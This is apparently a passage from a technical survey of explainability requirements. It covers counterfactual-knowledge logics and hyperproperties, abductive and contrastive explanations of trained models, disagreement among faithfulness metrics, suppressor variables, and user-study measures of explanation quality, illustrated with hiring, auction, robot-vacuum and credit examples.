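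Suppose a woman applies for an IT job when the recruiter wants a woman for sales, and she gets no offer. In both versions, she would have got an offer if she had applied for sales.

If the preference is hidden, however, she cannot distinguish what happened from an execution in which the recruiter wanted a woman for accounting. Applying for sales would also have failed in that execution, so she does not know that it would have worked in the actual round. She does not know that accounting would have worked either, because in the actual round it would have failed. For every pair of attributes, some preference consistent with everything she has seen would have made that pair fail, so this version violates ICE.

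If the applicant can see the recruiter's preference, then in every execution she cannot rule out, the recruiter is looking for a woman in sales. Applying for sales would have succeeded in all of these executions, so she knows what would have changed the outcome. The same reasoning holds for the other combinations of application and preference, so this version of the system passes the check.

Two details of the formula need attention before anyone uses it. First, the formula also applies to the empty state where both versions start. Nobody has applied yet, so no change could produce an offer. Strictly, both versions fail there, and an engineer would have to exempt the first step. Second, the formula again allows an irrelevant condition in an explanation. "Sales and female" counts as her explanation, although she was already applying as a woman and only the job had to change. Finkbeiner and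 Siber show how to exclude this by adding that neither α nor β alone might have led to an offer. Single attributes must then also count as explanations, or this round would have none.

### Weak, general and external explainability

Under the *weak* variant, the applicant only has to know that some other application would have succeeded, not which one. The version with the hidden preference meets this requirement. Finkbeiner and Siber's formula for this variant does not quite match their description, because it puts the "or" inside the condition of the counterfactual. The condition then covers every possible application, including the one she made. When she is rejected, the closest execution that satisfies the condition is the actual one, which has no offer, so the formula is false. Moving the "or" outside the counterfactual but keeping it inside the K would fix this.

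The *general* variant also accepts explanations that depend on things the applicant cannot control. Finkbeiner and Siber change the example so that applicants cannot qualify for accounting, although the recruiter may still want an accountant. If the recruiter does want one, no change to the application would help, and the system fails ICE even if the applicant sees the preference. She then knows that she might have got the offer if the recruiter had wanted someone for IT, and the general variant accepts this as an explanation. Any system that satisfies ICE also satisfies the general variant.

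*External* explainability concerns what one agent knows about the attributes or actions of another, such as whether the recruiter knows which application would have succeeded. Someone who plans to apply again presumably needs an internal explanation, while someone who wants to challenge the decision may find a general one more useful.

### Why a log cannot settle the matter

The round with the IT applicant can occur with the same events in both hiring systems, but only one of them passes. An auditor who read the log of that round could not tell which system produced it.

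ICE is therefore a *hyperproperty*, a term from computer security for a condition on the whole set of a system's executions. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, contrast this with ordinary properties such as "the system never writes to the network after reading from a file", which one can check on each execution separately. Their standard example of a hyperproperty is a rule that commands from users with high security clearance must not affect what users with low clearance see. Applying this rule to one execution requires knowing whether the system also allows another that looks the same to the low-clearance users but lacks the secret commands. According to Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, requirements about knowledge generally belong to this class. To check ICE, one has to compare an execution with those that look the same to the applicant,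 and then compare each of these with the closest executions that have a different application.

This creates a problem for developers, who often start from a loose specification and remove options until they have a program. If the specification satisfies an ordinary property, so does the program, but Clarkson and Schneider show that this may not hold for a hyperproperty. In their example, the specification allows a system to output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A program that always outputs the secret bit meets this specification but reveals the secret.

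Explainability can disappear in the same way. The hiring system without qualified accountants is the original system with some executions removed, and it no longer satisfies ICE. A team that has proved ICE for a design therefore has to prove it again for the implementation, whereas a proof that cars never collide still holds after designers remove some of the cars' possible behaviours.

### What decidability promises

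Finkbeiner and Siber rely on *model checking*, in which a program determines whether all the behaviour of a system model satisfies a formula. They prove that this problem is decidable for their logic if the model has finitely many states, meaning that an algorithm exists that always finishes with the right answer. They translate each formula into a logic that can compare several executions at the same step and for which a model-checking algorithm already existed. The logic in their earlier paper, *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (2023), could not have handled ICE because it had no knowledge operator and its checking method allowed counterfactuals only at the outermost level of a formula.

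The problem is decidable, but the time needed for the translation grows as a tower of exponents (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on), which gets higher with each knowledge operator or counterfactual nested inside another. Finkbeiner and Siber argue that checking formulas about knowledge and time is already this hard without counterfactuals, and that practical requirements such as ICE nest only a few operators. They present no working tool for this logic.

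A positive result also holds only for the model, as with correctness by deduction. It shows that the applicant could work out the reason from what she observes, but it does not give her an explanation.

### Explaining a loss without revealing the bids

A companion paper, *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025), adds a working program and addresses the risk that explanations reveal too much. In its example, an applicant learns that an employer rejected her because she asked for too much pay. If she then sees the employer accept a very similar applicant, she can infer something about that person's salary.

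Their main example is a Dutch auction, in which the price falls step by step and the first bidder wins. Suppose Bidder 2 bids at the second step and Bidder 1 at the third. Bidder 1 has lost because of staying silent during the first two steps. (A bid at the second step would have tied, and the system might have resolved the tie in Bidder 1's favour.)

The requirement now has the form

□ ( ψ → ∃X. K<sub>a</sub> ( X causes ψ ) ),

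where ψ is the event to explain and X a cause among *a*'s own actions. Whenever ψ occurs, there must be some X that *a* knows to be its cause. Finkbeiner and colleagues call this Internal *Causal* Explainability, which they also shorten to ICE. The hiring formula could list every pair of attributes, but no finite list would do here, because a cause can extend over any number of steps. If the first bid came only at the tenth step, the cause of Bidder 1's loss would be ten steps of silence.

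Each event has only one cause under Finkbeiner and colleagues' definition, so the algorithm doesn't need to search through all possible causes. It checks whether the cause is the same in all the executions that look alike to Bidder 1, because that is exactly when Bidder 1 knows the cause. The algorithm covers all the requirements in the paper, but not every formula of the logic.

Finkbeiner and colleagues checked three versions of the auction, each with two to five bidders. In all three, bidders see their own bids, whether they have won, and when the auctioneer opens and closes the auction.

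| Version | What else bidders see | Cause among own actions | Cause among others' actions | Cause among all actions | Bidder 2's bids stay private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | nothing | no | no | no | yes |
| Public | all bids | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Signal | that the first bid has arrived | yes | no | no | only with three or more bidders |

In the blind auction, Bidder 1 cannot rule out that Bidder 2 bid at the first step, in which case only Bidder 1's failure to bid at that step would have mattered. Publishing all bids removes this doubt but also reveals what every bidder did. The third version broadcasts a signal when the first bid arrives, without revealing who made it. Bidder 1 then knows when it became too late to bid, which is all that an internal explanation requires. With only two bidders, however, a bidder who has not bid can infer from the signal that the other one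 has.

The privacy requirement is □ ¬K<sub>1</sub>(b<sub>2</sub>), meaning that Bidder 1 never knows that Bidder 2 is bidding. The formula still allows Bidder 1 to know that Bidder 2 has not bid. For example, until a signal comes, Bidder 1 knows that nobody has bid. A company that also wanted to hide that it had not bid would need a second formula.

Some systems need no extra information. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who sees only the result can still explain every loss. For example, a player who loses with rock knows that the opponent chose paper and that scissors would have won. Finkbeiner and colleagues also tested a variant with a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. A player who loses with rock now cannot tell whether the opponent chose paper or the well, so they don't know which move would have won. The variant therefore fails the internal requirement,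 but it passes the external one because players know which of the opponent's moves they would have beaten.

Each explainability check of the auction took about a second with two bidders and between seven and ten seconds with five. The largest test was a coin-matching game with 12 players and 4,096 transitions. Checking time grew only polynomially with the size of the model, but the model grows exponentially with the number of participants. These are toy systems, and a model of a real hiring platform would be far larger.

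### Which alternatives count as close

Lewis accepted that the similarity of worlds is partly vague. A model checker needs an exact rule, which someone has to choose. In the hiring example, one execution is at least as close as another if the second changes everything the first changes. Changing only the job is therefore closer than changing both the job and the gender, but changing only the job and changing only the gender are not comparable.

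The choice of rule can change whether a system counts as explainable. Suppose the recruiter wants a man for IT and a woman applies. Under the original rule, the version with the visible preference counts as explainable, because she knows that she might have got the offer as a man. Finkbeiner and Siber note that she cannot act on this explanation, and define a second rule that keeps the applicant's gender fixed. Under that rule, none of the alternatives she considers leads to an offer, so the same system fails ICE even though it shows her the same information.

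Neither rule suits every purpose. The second is better for career advice, but a lawyer preparing a discrimination case would want the first, because it shows that gender decided the outcome. A certificate that a system is "explainable" would therefore have to specify which rule was used.

### An applicant who forgets nothing

The operator K describes a person who remembers everything she has observed and keeps count of the steps. She also knows how the system works, because she considers only executions that the model allows, but a real applicant may not know that the recruiter looks at gender at all.

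The applicant's reasoning is perfect too. In logics of knowledge, agents know every logical consequence of what they know, a well-known problem that *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) discusses. A recruiter could exploit this by publishing each preference encoded as the product of two enormous prime numbers, with the smaller prime standing for the job and gender. The product determines the preference, so the applicant "knows" it and the system passes ICE, even if no computer could find the factors in her lifetime. A more ordinary example is a driver with access to the navigation system's message log, who would "know" the reason for the detour in this sense.

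Halpern and Pucella compare several more realistic notions of knowledge. In one, people know something only if they are aware of the concepts involved. In another, they know it only if a procedure they can carry out returns "yes". An explainability requirement could use the second notion to count only what a typical applicant can work out. Finkbeiner and Siber's proof of decidability does not cover a knowledge operator defined this way, and they leave aside which explanations matter to human users. Someone would also have to find out how real applicants reason about a rejection in order to describe the procedure.

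## Correctness when the behaviour comes from a learned component

Finkbeiner and Siber wrote the recruiter's rule into their model, so a program could check what follows from it. If the employer replaces the recruiter with a machine-learning model trained on past applications, nobody has written such a rule. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. The design documents describe the examples, the training procedure and the intended use, but not how the model decides. Likewise, no document specifies when the vacuum cleaner's map component should treat a patch of floor as blocked, so there is no rule from which to deduce an explanation.

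Engineers have the trained component itself, which is an exact mathematical function. They can translate it into logic and compute explanations that come with a guarantee, or they can run it on many inputs and measure how well an explanation matches its behaviour, which is called *fidelity* or faithfulness. Both approaches explain what the component does, whether or not it does the right thing. A logical copy of a badly trained map component is exact, but nobody has proved that its maps fit the home, so it is not a provably correct model as Schwammberger's definition requires.

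### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, defines two kinds of explanation with such a guarantee. Let κ be the function that the trained model computes, v the actual input and c = κ(v) the output. An *abductive explanation* answers the question "why c?". It is a set X of input features such that

∀x: ( ⋀<sub>i∈X</sub> x<sub>i</sub> = v<sub>i</sub> ) → κ(x) = c,

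and no smaller part of X meets the same condition. As long as the features in X keep their actual values, the output stays the same whatever values the other features take. A *contrastive explanation* answers the question "why not something else?". It is a set Y such that

∃x: ( ⋀<sub>i∉Y</sub> x<sub>i</sub> = v<sub>i</sub> ) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c,

again with no smaller part that would do. Changing only the features in Y can change the output.

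A small decision tree in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates these definitions. Its four yes-or-no features are unnamed, but they could stand for what the vacuum cleaner detects at a doorway. In a lit room, the tree returns the camera's reading. In a dark room, it returns "blocked" if the bumper detects contact, and otherwise the infrared sensor's reading.

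| Feature | Value this morning |
|---|---|
| Light | dark |
| Bumper | no contact |
| Camera | obstacle |
| Infrared sensor | obstacle |

The tree returned "blocked" after following a path with three conditions: the room was dark, the bumper reported no contact and the infrared sensor reported an obstacle. The obvious explanation lists all three, but the bumper is irrelevant because contact would also have led to "blocked". This leaves {light, infrared} as an abductive explanation. *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) reports that experiments with trees from state-of-the-art learning programs often found such needless conditions in more than 80% of the paths.

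{Camera, infrared} is another abductive explanation, because the tree returns "blocked" whenever both sensors report an obstacle, whether the room is dark or lit. There are also two contrastive explanations. One is {infrared}, because a clear infrared reading would have changed the output. The other is {light, camera}, because a lit room and a clear camera image would together have changed the output, but neither would have done so alone.

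The two kinds of explanation determine each other. Every abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that includes at least one from each contrastive explanation. In this example, it must contain the infrared sensor and either the light or the camera. Programs use this relationship to list all the explanations of an output.

To find a single abductive explanation, a program starts with all the features and tries to drop them one by one. Each time, it uses a solver to check whether some input matches the actual one on the remaining features but gets a different output. If no such input exists, the program drops the feature. If it tries the features in the order of the table, it drops the light and the bumper and ends with {camera, infrared}. In the reverse order, it ends with {light, infrared}.

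The order matters to the owner because the tree never uses the camera in a dark room. An explanation that mentions the camera in that case gives a valid guarantee but misdescribes how the tree reached its output. Deducing an explanation from a trained model therefore doesn't ensure that it names a cause, and deduction from a design model has the same weakness.

Because of this guarantee, abductive explanations cannot give the same reasons for opposite decisions, since the same input values would have to guarantee both. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe two friends who apply to the same bank for a loan. Clive learns that the bank declined his application because of his age range and income range, and Bessie learns that it approved hers for exactly the same reasons. Explanation programs that only observe a model's outputs can produce such pairs, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report similar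 cases at rates of up to 99.7% for some combinations of data and model.

### Limits of scale and assumptions about inputs

A solver needs the whole model in logical form. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev illustrate this with a tiny neural network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1. The network returns 1 if max(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 0.5, 0) is greater than 0. To express the maximum, they write x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 0.5 as t − s, where t and s are at least 0, and add a yes-or-no variable that forces one of them to be 0. Then t equals the maximum. For the input (1, 0), the network returns 1. Every input with x<sub>1</sub> = 1 gets the same output, so {x<sub>1</sub>} is an abductive explanation.

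Each neuron of this type adds another yes-or-no variable, and in the worst case each variable doubles the number of combinations that the solver has to consider. Marques-Silva's 2026 overview shows how much the type of model matters:

| Type of model | Computing one explanation |
|---|---|
| Decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers, monotonic classifiers | takes polynomial time |
| Random forests, boosted trees, decision lists | hard in theory, efficient in practice |
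| Neural networks | hard in theory, feasible in practice to some extent |
| Bayesian networks | hard in theory and in practice |

For neural networks, Marques-Silva sees no improvement since 2019 in computing abductive explanations that hold for all inputs. The progress has been in computing explanations that hold only for inputs within a certain distance of the actual one. If the map component were a large network that processes camera images, its engineers could perhaps guarantee that certain pixels determine the output for all images slightly different from the actual one, but not for every image.

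Another way around the problem is to replace "all inputs" with "all inputs in a sample", such as the training data. A program can then find an abductive explanation in polynomial time without using the model's internals. However, the guarantee may rest on very little data. In one of Marques-Silva's examples, the sample has seven rows, and the input to explain has the value 1 for all four features. Three rows have x<sub>1</sub> = 1, and all three have the same output, so {x<sub>1</sub>} is an abductive explanation. {x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>4</sub>} is one too, but only because no other row in the sample has the value 1 for both features.

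The program that computes an explanation can also contain errors. Marques-Silva cites work that found bugs in publicly available logic-based explainers, so a guarantee about an explanation depends on the explainer being implemented correctly.

When the definition does cover all inputs, it includes combinations that never occur. Suppose the camera and the infrared sensor always agree in real homes. An obstacle reported by the infrared sensor would then be enough for "blocked", with or without light. The program would still add the light or the camera to the explanation to cover cases where the sensors disagree. Engineers can exclude impossible combinations by adding constraints, an approach researchers have also studied. This makes the explanations shorter, but they hold only if the constraints do. A glass door that only one of the sensors detects would violate the constraint that they always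 agree. Engineers should therefore state the constraints along with the guarantee, as with idealised models of the home.

### Measuring fidelity

When no guarantee is possible, engineers can measure how well an explanation matches the model. The literature offers many measures under many names. In *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) compared fifteen earlier surveys and grouped their findings into eleven criteria. One of these, fidelity, is the accuracy of the explanation with respect to the model. It appeared in seven of the surveys, and the criterion also includes "faithfulness", "description accuracy" and other terms. In 2023, a systematic review by Nauta and colleagues organised the field around twelve quality properties of explanations, including correctness and completeness.

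Researchers often divide fidelity into *soundness* and *completeness*, but they do not agree on what completeness means. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) defines soundness as how closely an explanation adheres to the model, and completeness as how well it carries over to similar cases. In *Correct Explanations and How to Define Them*, Singh and Cyras (2025) call explaining sound if the model behaves as the explanations describe, and complete if one can give explanations for the model's outputs on any inputs. They define correctness in terms of these two properties. For each of three forms of explanation (feature importance, counterfactuals and rules), they formulate both properties and define at least one general metric for each. Correctness is then a matter of degree, because the metrics measure how far a set of explanations meets each property.

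The decision tree for the doorway shows what such metrics could look like. Eight of the 16 possible inputs meet the condition of the rule "if the infrared sensor reports an obstacle, the output is 'blocked'". The tree returns "blocked" for six of those eight, so one could call the rule 75% sound. The rule is also incomplete, because it does not explain the output for the other eight inputs. A set of abductive explanations can be complete in Singh and Cyras's sense, because every input has at least one such explanation.

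The 75% figure gives all 16 inputs equal weight. If the camera and the infrared sensor always agree, the two exceptions never occur and the same rule is 100% sound. A fidelity score therefore means little without a description of the inputs used to compute it.

A rule predicts what the model will do, as does a counterfactual such as "had the infrared reading been clear, the output would have been 'clear'", so an engineer can test either by running the model. It is less obvious how to test feature importance scores. If a program gives the infrared sensor an importance of 0.6 and the camera 0.3, the engineer first has to decide what these scores imply about the model's behaviour.

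### Three criteria with three different winners

This decision can reverse the result of a comparison, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved with a small example. They compare three common criteria:

- *Infidelity* measures how far the importance values are from the actual changes in the model's score when someone changes the input. Low values are better.
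- *Sufficiency* measures how much the score falls when only the most important features remain. Low values are better.
- *Comprehensiveness* measures how much the score falls when one removes the most important features. High values are better.

Their example is a model with four features that can each be present or absent. The model gives the input with all four features a score of 20. Other combinations get lower scores:

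| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

Three explanations, here called A, B and C, assign different importance values to the four features. To measure infidelity, Shanklin and colleagues remove one feature at a time and average the squared differences between each importance value and the resulting fall in the score. The falls are 12, 3, 2 and 1, which match the values in A, so its infidelity is 0. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they use the two features with the highest importance values, which in A are features 1 and 2. To test sufficiency, they keep only these two, and the score falls by 19, from 20 to 1. To test comprehensiveness, they remove them, and the score falls by 14, from 20 to 6.

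| Explanation | Importance of features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first on one criterion. A has a perfect infidelity score but ranks last on the other two criteria, while C ranks last on infidelity and first on comprehensiveness. The rankings differ because the features interact. Feature 1 makes a large difference when the other three are present, but features 1 and 2 together have almost no effect without the other two.

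The model in this example is fully known and all the figures are exact, so better measurement would not remove the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. An explanation is faithful if what it claims about the model is accurate, but a list of importance values can be read as a prediction of score changes, a claim that the top features are enough, or a claim that the model depends on them. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) makes a similar distinction, deriving two fundamental forms of counterfactual explanation, necessary and sufficient reasons, from a set of axioms.

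### What a requirement for "faithful" explanations leaves open

A contract that only requires "faithful" explanations would let the supplier of this model deliver A, B or C and pick the criterion that suits it. Before setting a threshold, the customer therefore has to specify what the explanation claims, which changes to the input count as tests of that claim, and how to combine the results into one score.

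Shanklin and colleagues examine a case where the choice affects people. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The official interpretation requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons with a variant of Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among participants. Their variant replaces the factors of an approved reference profile with the applicant's, one at a time, and averages each factor's effect over all possible orders.

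Suppose a short credit history and high use of credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. If each factor's contribution is averaged over all the orders in which the factors can be added, the short history and the high use of credit get 2 points each, because whichever of the two is added second gets all 4. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore list the late payments and the inquiries. If the entry for credit use were wrong, correcting it would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

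Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can miss factors that interact. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how notices should treat such interactions. They do find good grounds for comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, since the law is meant to help people learn where they fell short. The bank's researchers allow this comparison, but their illustration uses a much stronger profile. Requiring explanations to be "faithful" would not have settled how to treat interactions or whom to compare the applicant with.

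### Credit for features unrelated to the target

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection to fidelity as a standard. In *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, they argue that popular explanation methods attribute importance to features unrelated to what the model is supposed to predict, and that faithfulness metrics encourage this.

Their argument depends on *suppressor variables*, features that carry no information about the target by themselves but help a model remove noise from another feature. In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model needs the patient's age to judge a reading. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple algebraic example. The first feature is x<sub>1</sub> = s + d, where s is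 the signal and d a disturbance, and the second is x<sub>2</sub> = d. The model recovers the signal exactly by computing x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>.

Suppose a patient's measured blood pressure is s + d, where s is the part that indicates disease and d is the normal pressure for the patient's age. Two patients both measure 140, but the normal pressure is 120 for the younger one and 140 for the older one. The model subtracts d from the measured pressure and gets 20 for the younger patient, who is ill, and 0 for the older patient, who is healthy. Its weights are 1 for the measured pressure and −1 for d. Methods that read importance from these weights assign age as much importance as blood pressure, although age alone does not reveal who is ill.

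Haufe and colleagues cite proofs that this happens with many well-known methods, including LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. A physician who sees the result might conclude that age is a risk factor for the disease. Another physician, who knows that it isn't, might reject a model that works perfectly. If the feature were gender or race, an auditor might suspect discrimination when the model was only removing the effect of that attribute from another measurement.

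Faithfulness metrics do not expose the problem. Many remove a feature and check whether the model's predictions get worse. Without age, the model gets the same reading of 140 for both patients and can't tell them apart, so its predictions get worse and a method that gives age high importance looks faithful. Haufe and colleagues therefore want researchers to define the question an explanation should answer before designing a method, and then test the method on artificial data for which they know the right answer. They suggest that, at a minimum, a feature the method marks as important should be statistically associated with the target.

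### Truth about the model and truth about the world

But age does matter to this model. If a clerk enters the older patient's age wrongly and the normal value becomes 120, the model will report a healthy person as ill, and an explanation that gave age no importance would hide the source of the error. Haufe and colleagues doubt that changing age alone helps anyone understand a model, because a real change in age would also affect blood pressure, so the altered data would not follow the process that generated the original data. But databases contain typing errors and robots have broken sensors, so engineers need to know what the model does with such inputs.

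Age is "unrelated to the target" only in the sense that, among all patients, it does not help predict who is ill. But among patients who measure 140, the younger ones are more likely to be ill, because 140 is further above their normal value. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes this effect as collider bias, in which two independent causes become associated once their common result is known. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), which supplied some of the proofs for Haufe and colleagues' argument, also notes that models use such conditional dependencies to predict more accurately.

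Both sides are right, but about different statements. "The model's output depends on the age entry" describes the model, and one can test it by changing the entry. "Older people are more likely to have the disease" describes the world, and it is false in the example. The number that an attribution method assigns to age supports the first statement, but readers easily take it as support for the second.

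Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, similarly distinguished two ways of computing Shapley values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the *interventional* version shows how the prediction would change if a feature were set to a baseline value. The *conditional* version shows how the expected prediction changes once the feature's value is observed, so it also reflects what that value reveals about the other features. Chen and colleagues recommend choosing by application: the interventional version suits a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what the lender's model responds to, and the conditional version suits a biologist looking for relationships in nature. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) counters that conditional values are true to both the model and the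 data, but it also chooses by setting, preferring interventional values in court and conditional values in a hospital.

The conditional version still credits suppressors. *Explainable AI needs formalization*, the 2026 journal version of Haufe and colleagues' paper, lists it among the methods that do so. This makes sense, because age changes the expected prediction once the blood pressure is known.

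*XAI-TRIS*, a set of test images for measuring false attributions, offers a more promising remedy. It recommends that methods either highlight only the truly important features or tell the user which highlighted features are suppressors. For the two patients, the explanation would then list blood pressure as evidence of disease and age as a correction to the reading. This would give both the physician and the clerk who made the typing error the information they need.

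### Explanations as verifiable hypotheses

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes a framework in which a model, or a part of it, is explainable if someone can provide a verifiable hypothesis about its behaviour. For example, anyone with access to the model can check the hypothesis "The model subtracts the normal value for the patient's age from the measured pressure". Each explanation consists of a hypothesis, in words that people can understand, and evidence that it is accurate. A list of importance values does not count as an explanation because it contains no hypothesis, but it can serve as evidence for one.

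Merry and colleagues represent a model as a graph of computing steps and attach a hypothesis to each part. For example, if a part computes β<sub>1</sub>(age − 50)² + β<sub>0</sub>, with β<sub>1</sub> positive, the hypothesis is that it creates a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50. The evidence is that the slope, 2β<sub>1</sub>(age − 50), is zero at 50 and the second derivative is positive. If a part is too complicated for algebra, engineers can test the hypothesis by experiment, for instance by removing the part and observing what changes. Such tests show only that the hypothesis fits the observed behaviour, so an unusual input may still contradict it.

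A complete explanation must cover how the parts combine as well as the parts themselves. If one part computes a risk from age and another a risk from blood pressure, the model might add the two or multiply them. Each combination needs its own hypothesis and evidence, up to the complete model. A model that someone can explain completely in this way is *inherently explainable*. Merry and colleagues present this as a sufficient condition, so a model that fails it may still be explainable by other means. They apply the test to PREDICT, a statistical model of cardiovascular risk that doctors in New Zealand use, and explain it fully.

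The proposal deals with two of the problems with fidelity. Because a hypothesis makes an explicit claim, there is less room to choose a convenient criterion afterwards, and it can describe the role of a suppressor instead of reducing it to a number. It seems less helpful for large networks. An engineer could truthfully write "this neuron adds up its inputs" for each of a million neurons, but would still have to explain in understandable words how they work together. Merry and colleagues' test therefore depends on what the intended audience can understand. It also depends on what the audience accepts as evidence, because Merry and colleagues call a claim verifiable only if the audience considers some method of checking it adequate. The same model might pass for a hospital that accepts experiments but fail for a regulator that insists on a proof.

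Merry and colleagues also accept that a model can be fully explained and still be wrong. The calculation for the U-shaped curve proves that the model assigns the lowest risk at age 50, but medical data are needed to establish whether people of that age really have the lowest risk.

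## Goodness as measured understanding by a group of recipients

Like Merry and colleagues' test, Schwammberger's second definition depends on the audience. An explanation *E* is good if it stems from a correct explanation *E<sub>c</sub>* and measurably helps a group of recipients *G* to understand the explanandum *X*.

An explanation's goodness therefore depends on the group that receives it. A list of sensor readings from the vacuum cleaner may be a good explanation for repair technicians but not for owners. Schwammberger plans a separate explanation model for each group. A model with too much information takes longer to search, and one with too little leaves some behaviour unexplained.

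Whether an explanation is good is also an empirical question, so Schwammberger calls for user studies. The word "helps" implies a comparison, for instance between owners who have read the message and owners who have not. The definition sets no minimum difference, so an explanation could count as good because a very large study detected an improvement too small to matter. A group's average understanding can also rise even though the message misleads some members.

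A false message cannot be good under this definition, even if it helps someone, as the one about the cable did. The definition also excludes messages that are true only by luck, such as "obstacle in the doorway" from an app that displays this for every missed room, because nobody deduced the message from anything about the robot.

### Goodness judged in advance

The term "goodness" comes from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), which uses it differently. In that paper, researchers can judge goodness from the explanation alone, before any user has seen it, by features such as clarity and precision. The paper provides a checklist for designing or evaluating explanations. In a proper experiment, the researchers who fill it in are not the ones who built the system.

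Hoffman and colleagues separately measure *explanation satisfaction*, the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Users fill in the satisfaction scale after working with the system and receiving its explanations. They rate eight statements from 1 to 5, for example that the explanation has enough detail, is useful to their goals, and lets them judge when to trust the system.

To develop the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers which of nine draft statements were essential or useful. They dropped a statement about irrelevant details that many participants had found confusing. Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.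 (Eight ratings of up to 5 add up to at most 40, so the volunteers presumably used another version of the scale.) The bad explanations contained some false statements but were also sparse and padded with irrelevant details, so the test cannot show whether people give lower ratings to an explanation that is false but otherwise well made.

Neither the checklist nor the satisfaction scale measures goodness in Schwammberger's sense. The researchers who complete the checklist usually don't belong to the target group, and the users who complete the scale can feel that they understand when they don't. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Rozenblit and Keil, who had people produce diagrams explaining everyday objects and found that they had systematically overestimated their own understanding. None of the scale's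 eight statements covers whether the explanation is true, which most users could not judge.

Hoffman and colleagues aim beyond satisfaction and expect good, satisfying explanations to improve the user's *mental model*, the user's picture of how the system works. A better mental model should then lead to appropriate trust and better performance, and they recommend measuring each of these separately. Schwammberger mentions that good explanations should increase trust as well as understanding. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) adds that explanations should increase trust only where it is justified. If the vacuum cleaner has a badly trained map component, a good explanation should make its owner trust the map less.

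### Comprehensibility, fidelity and assessability

In *How to Evaluate Explainability?* (2022), Speith proposes three criteria for the information that a system provides, and a later dissertation, *Building Bridges for Better Machines* (Speith, 2023), defines them:

- *Comprehensibility*: the system conveys the information in a way that people can understand.
- *Fidelity*: the information gives the real reasons for the behaviour. It may omit or simplify details, but it must not contain outright lies.
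- *Assessability*: the information allows someone to assess whether the system meets a particular goal, such as safety or fairness.

Assessability is needed because a clear and faithful explanation can be irrelevant to what the recipient wants to find out. "The robot skipped the bedroom because of a cable" does not help an owner who wants to know whether the robot sends pictures of the bedroom to the manufacturer. Speith describes two hiring systems that both rank an applicant called April last. One does so because she is the least qualified, the other because she is Black and a woman. Since the rankings are identical, one must know the real reasons to judge whether April was discriminated against. Speith argues that statistics about the system as a whole are not enough, because each individual decision matters.

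Speith keeps the criteria separate, so an engineer can see which one an explanation fails. Speith rates LIME, for example, as comprehensible and useful for assessment but very weak on fidelity. Although unfaithful reasons seem a poor basis for assessment, Speith cites experiments in which LIME helped participants identify wrong classifications and even improve the classifier. An approximation can evidently be good enough to find some faults, but that does not make it good enough to rule faults out.

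Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, combine the criteria much as Schwammberger's definition does. They hold that an explanation can be intelligible without being faithful, or faithful without being intelligible, but that a useful one must reach a minimum level of both. They require a high level of faithfulness, whereas Schwammberger requires a proof, so their standard can also apply to large learned models.

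*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) recommends checking an explanation method's consistency, then its plausibility, then its fidelity. Medical experts assess the usefulness of its explanations only if the method passes all three checks. This saves the experts' time and keeps misleading explanations away from them.

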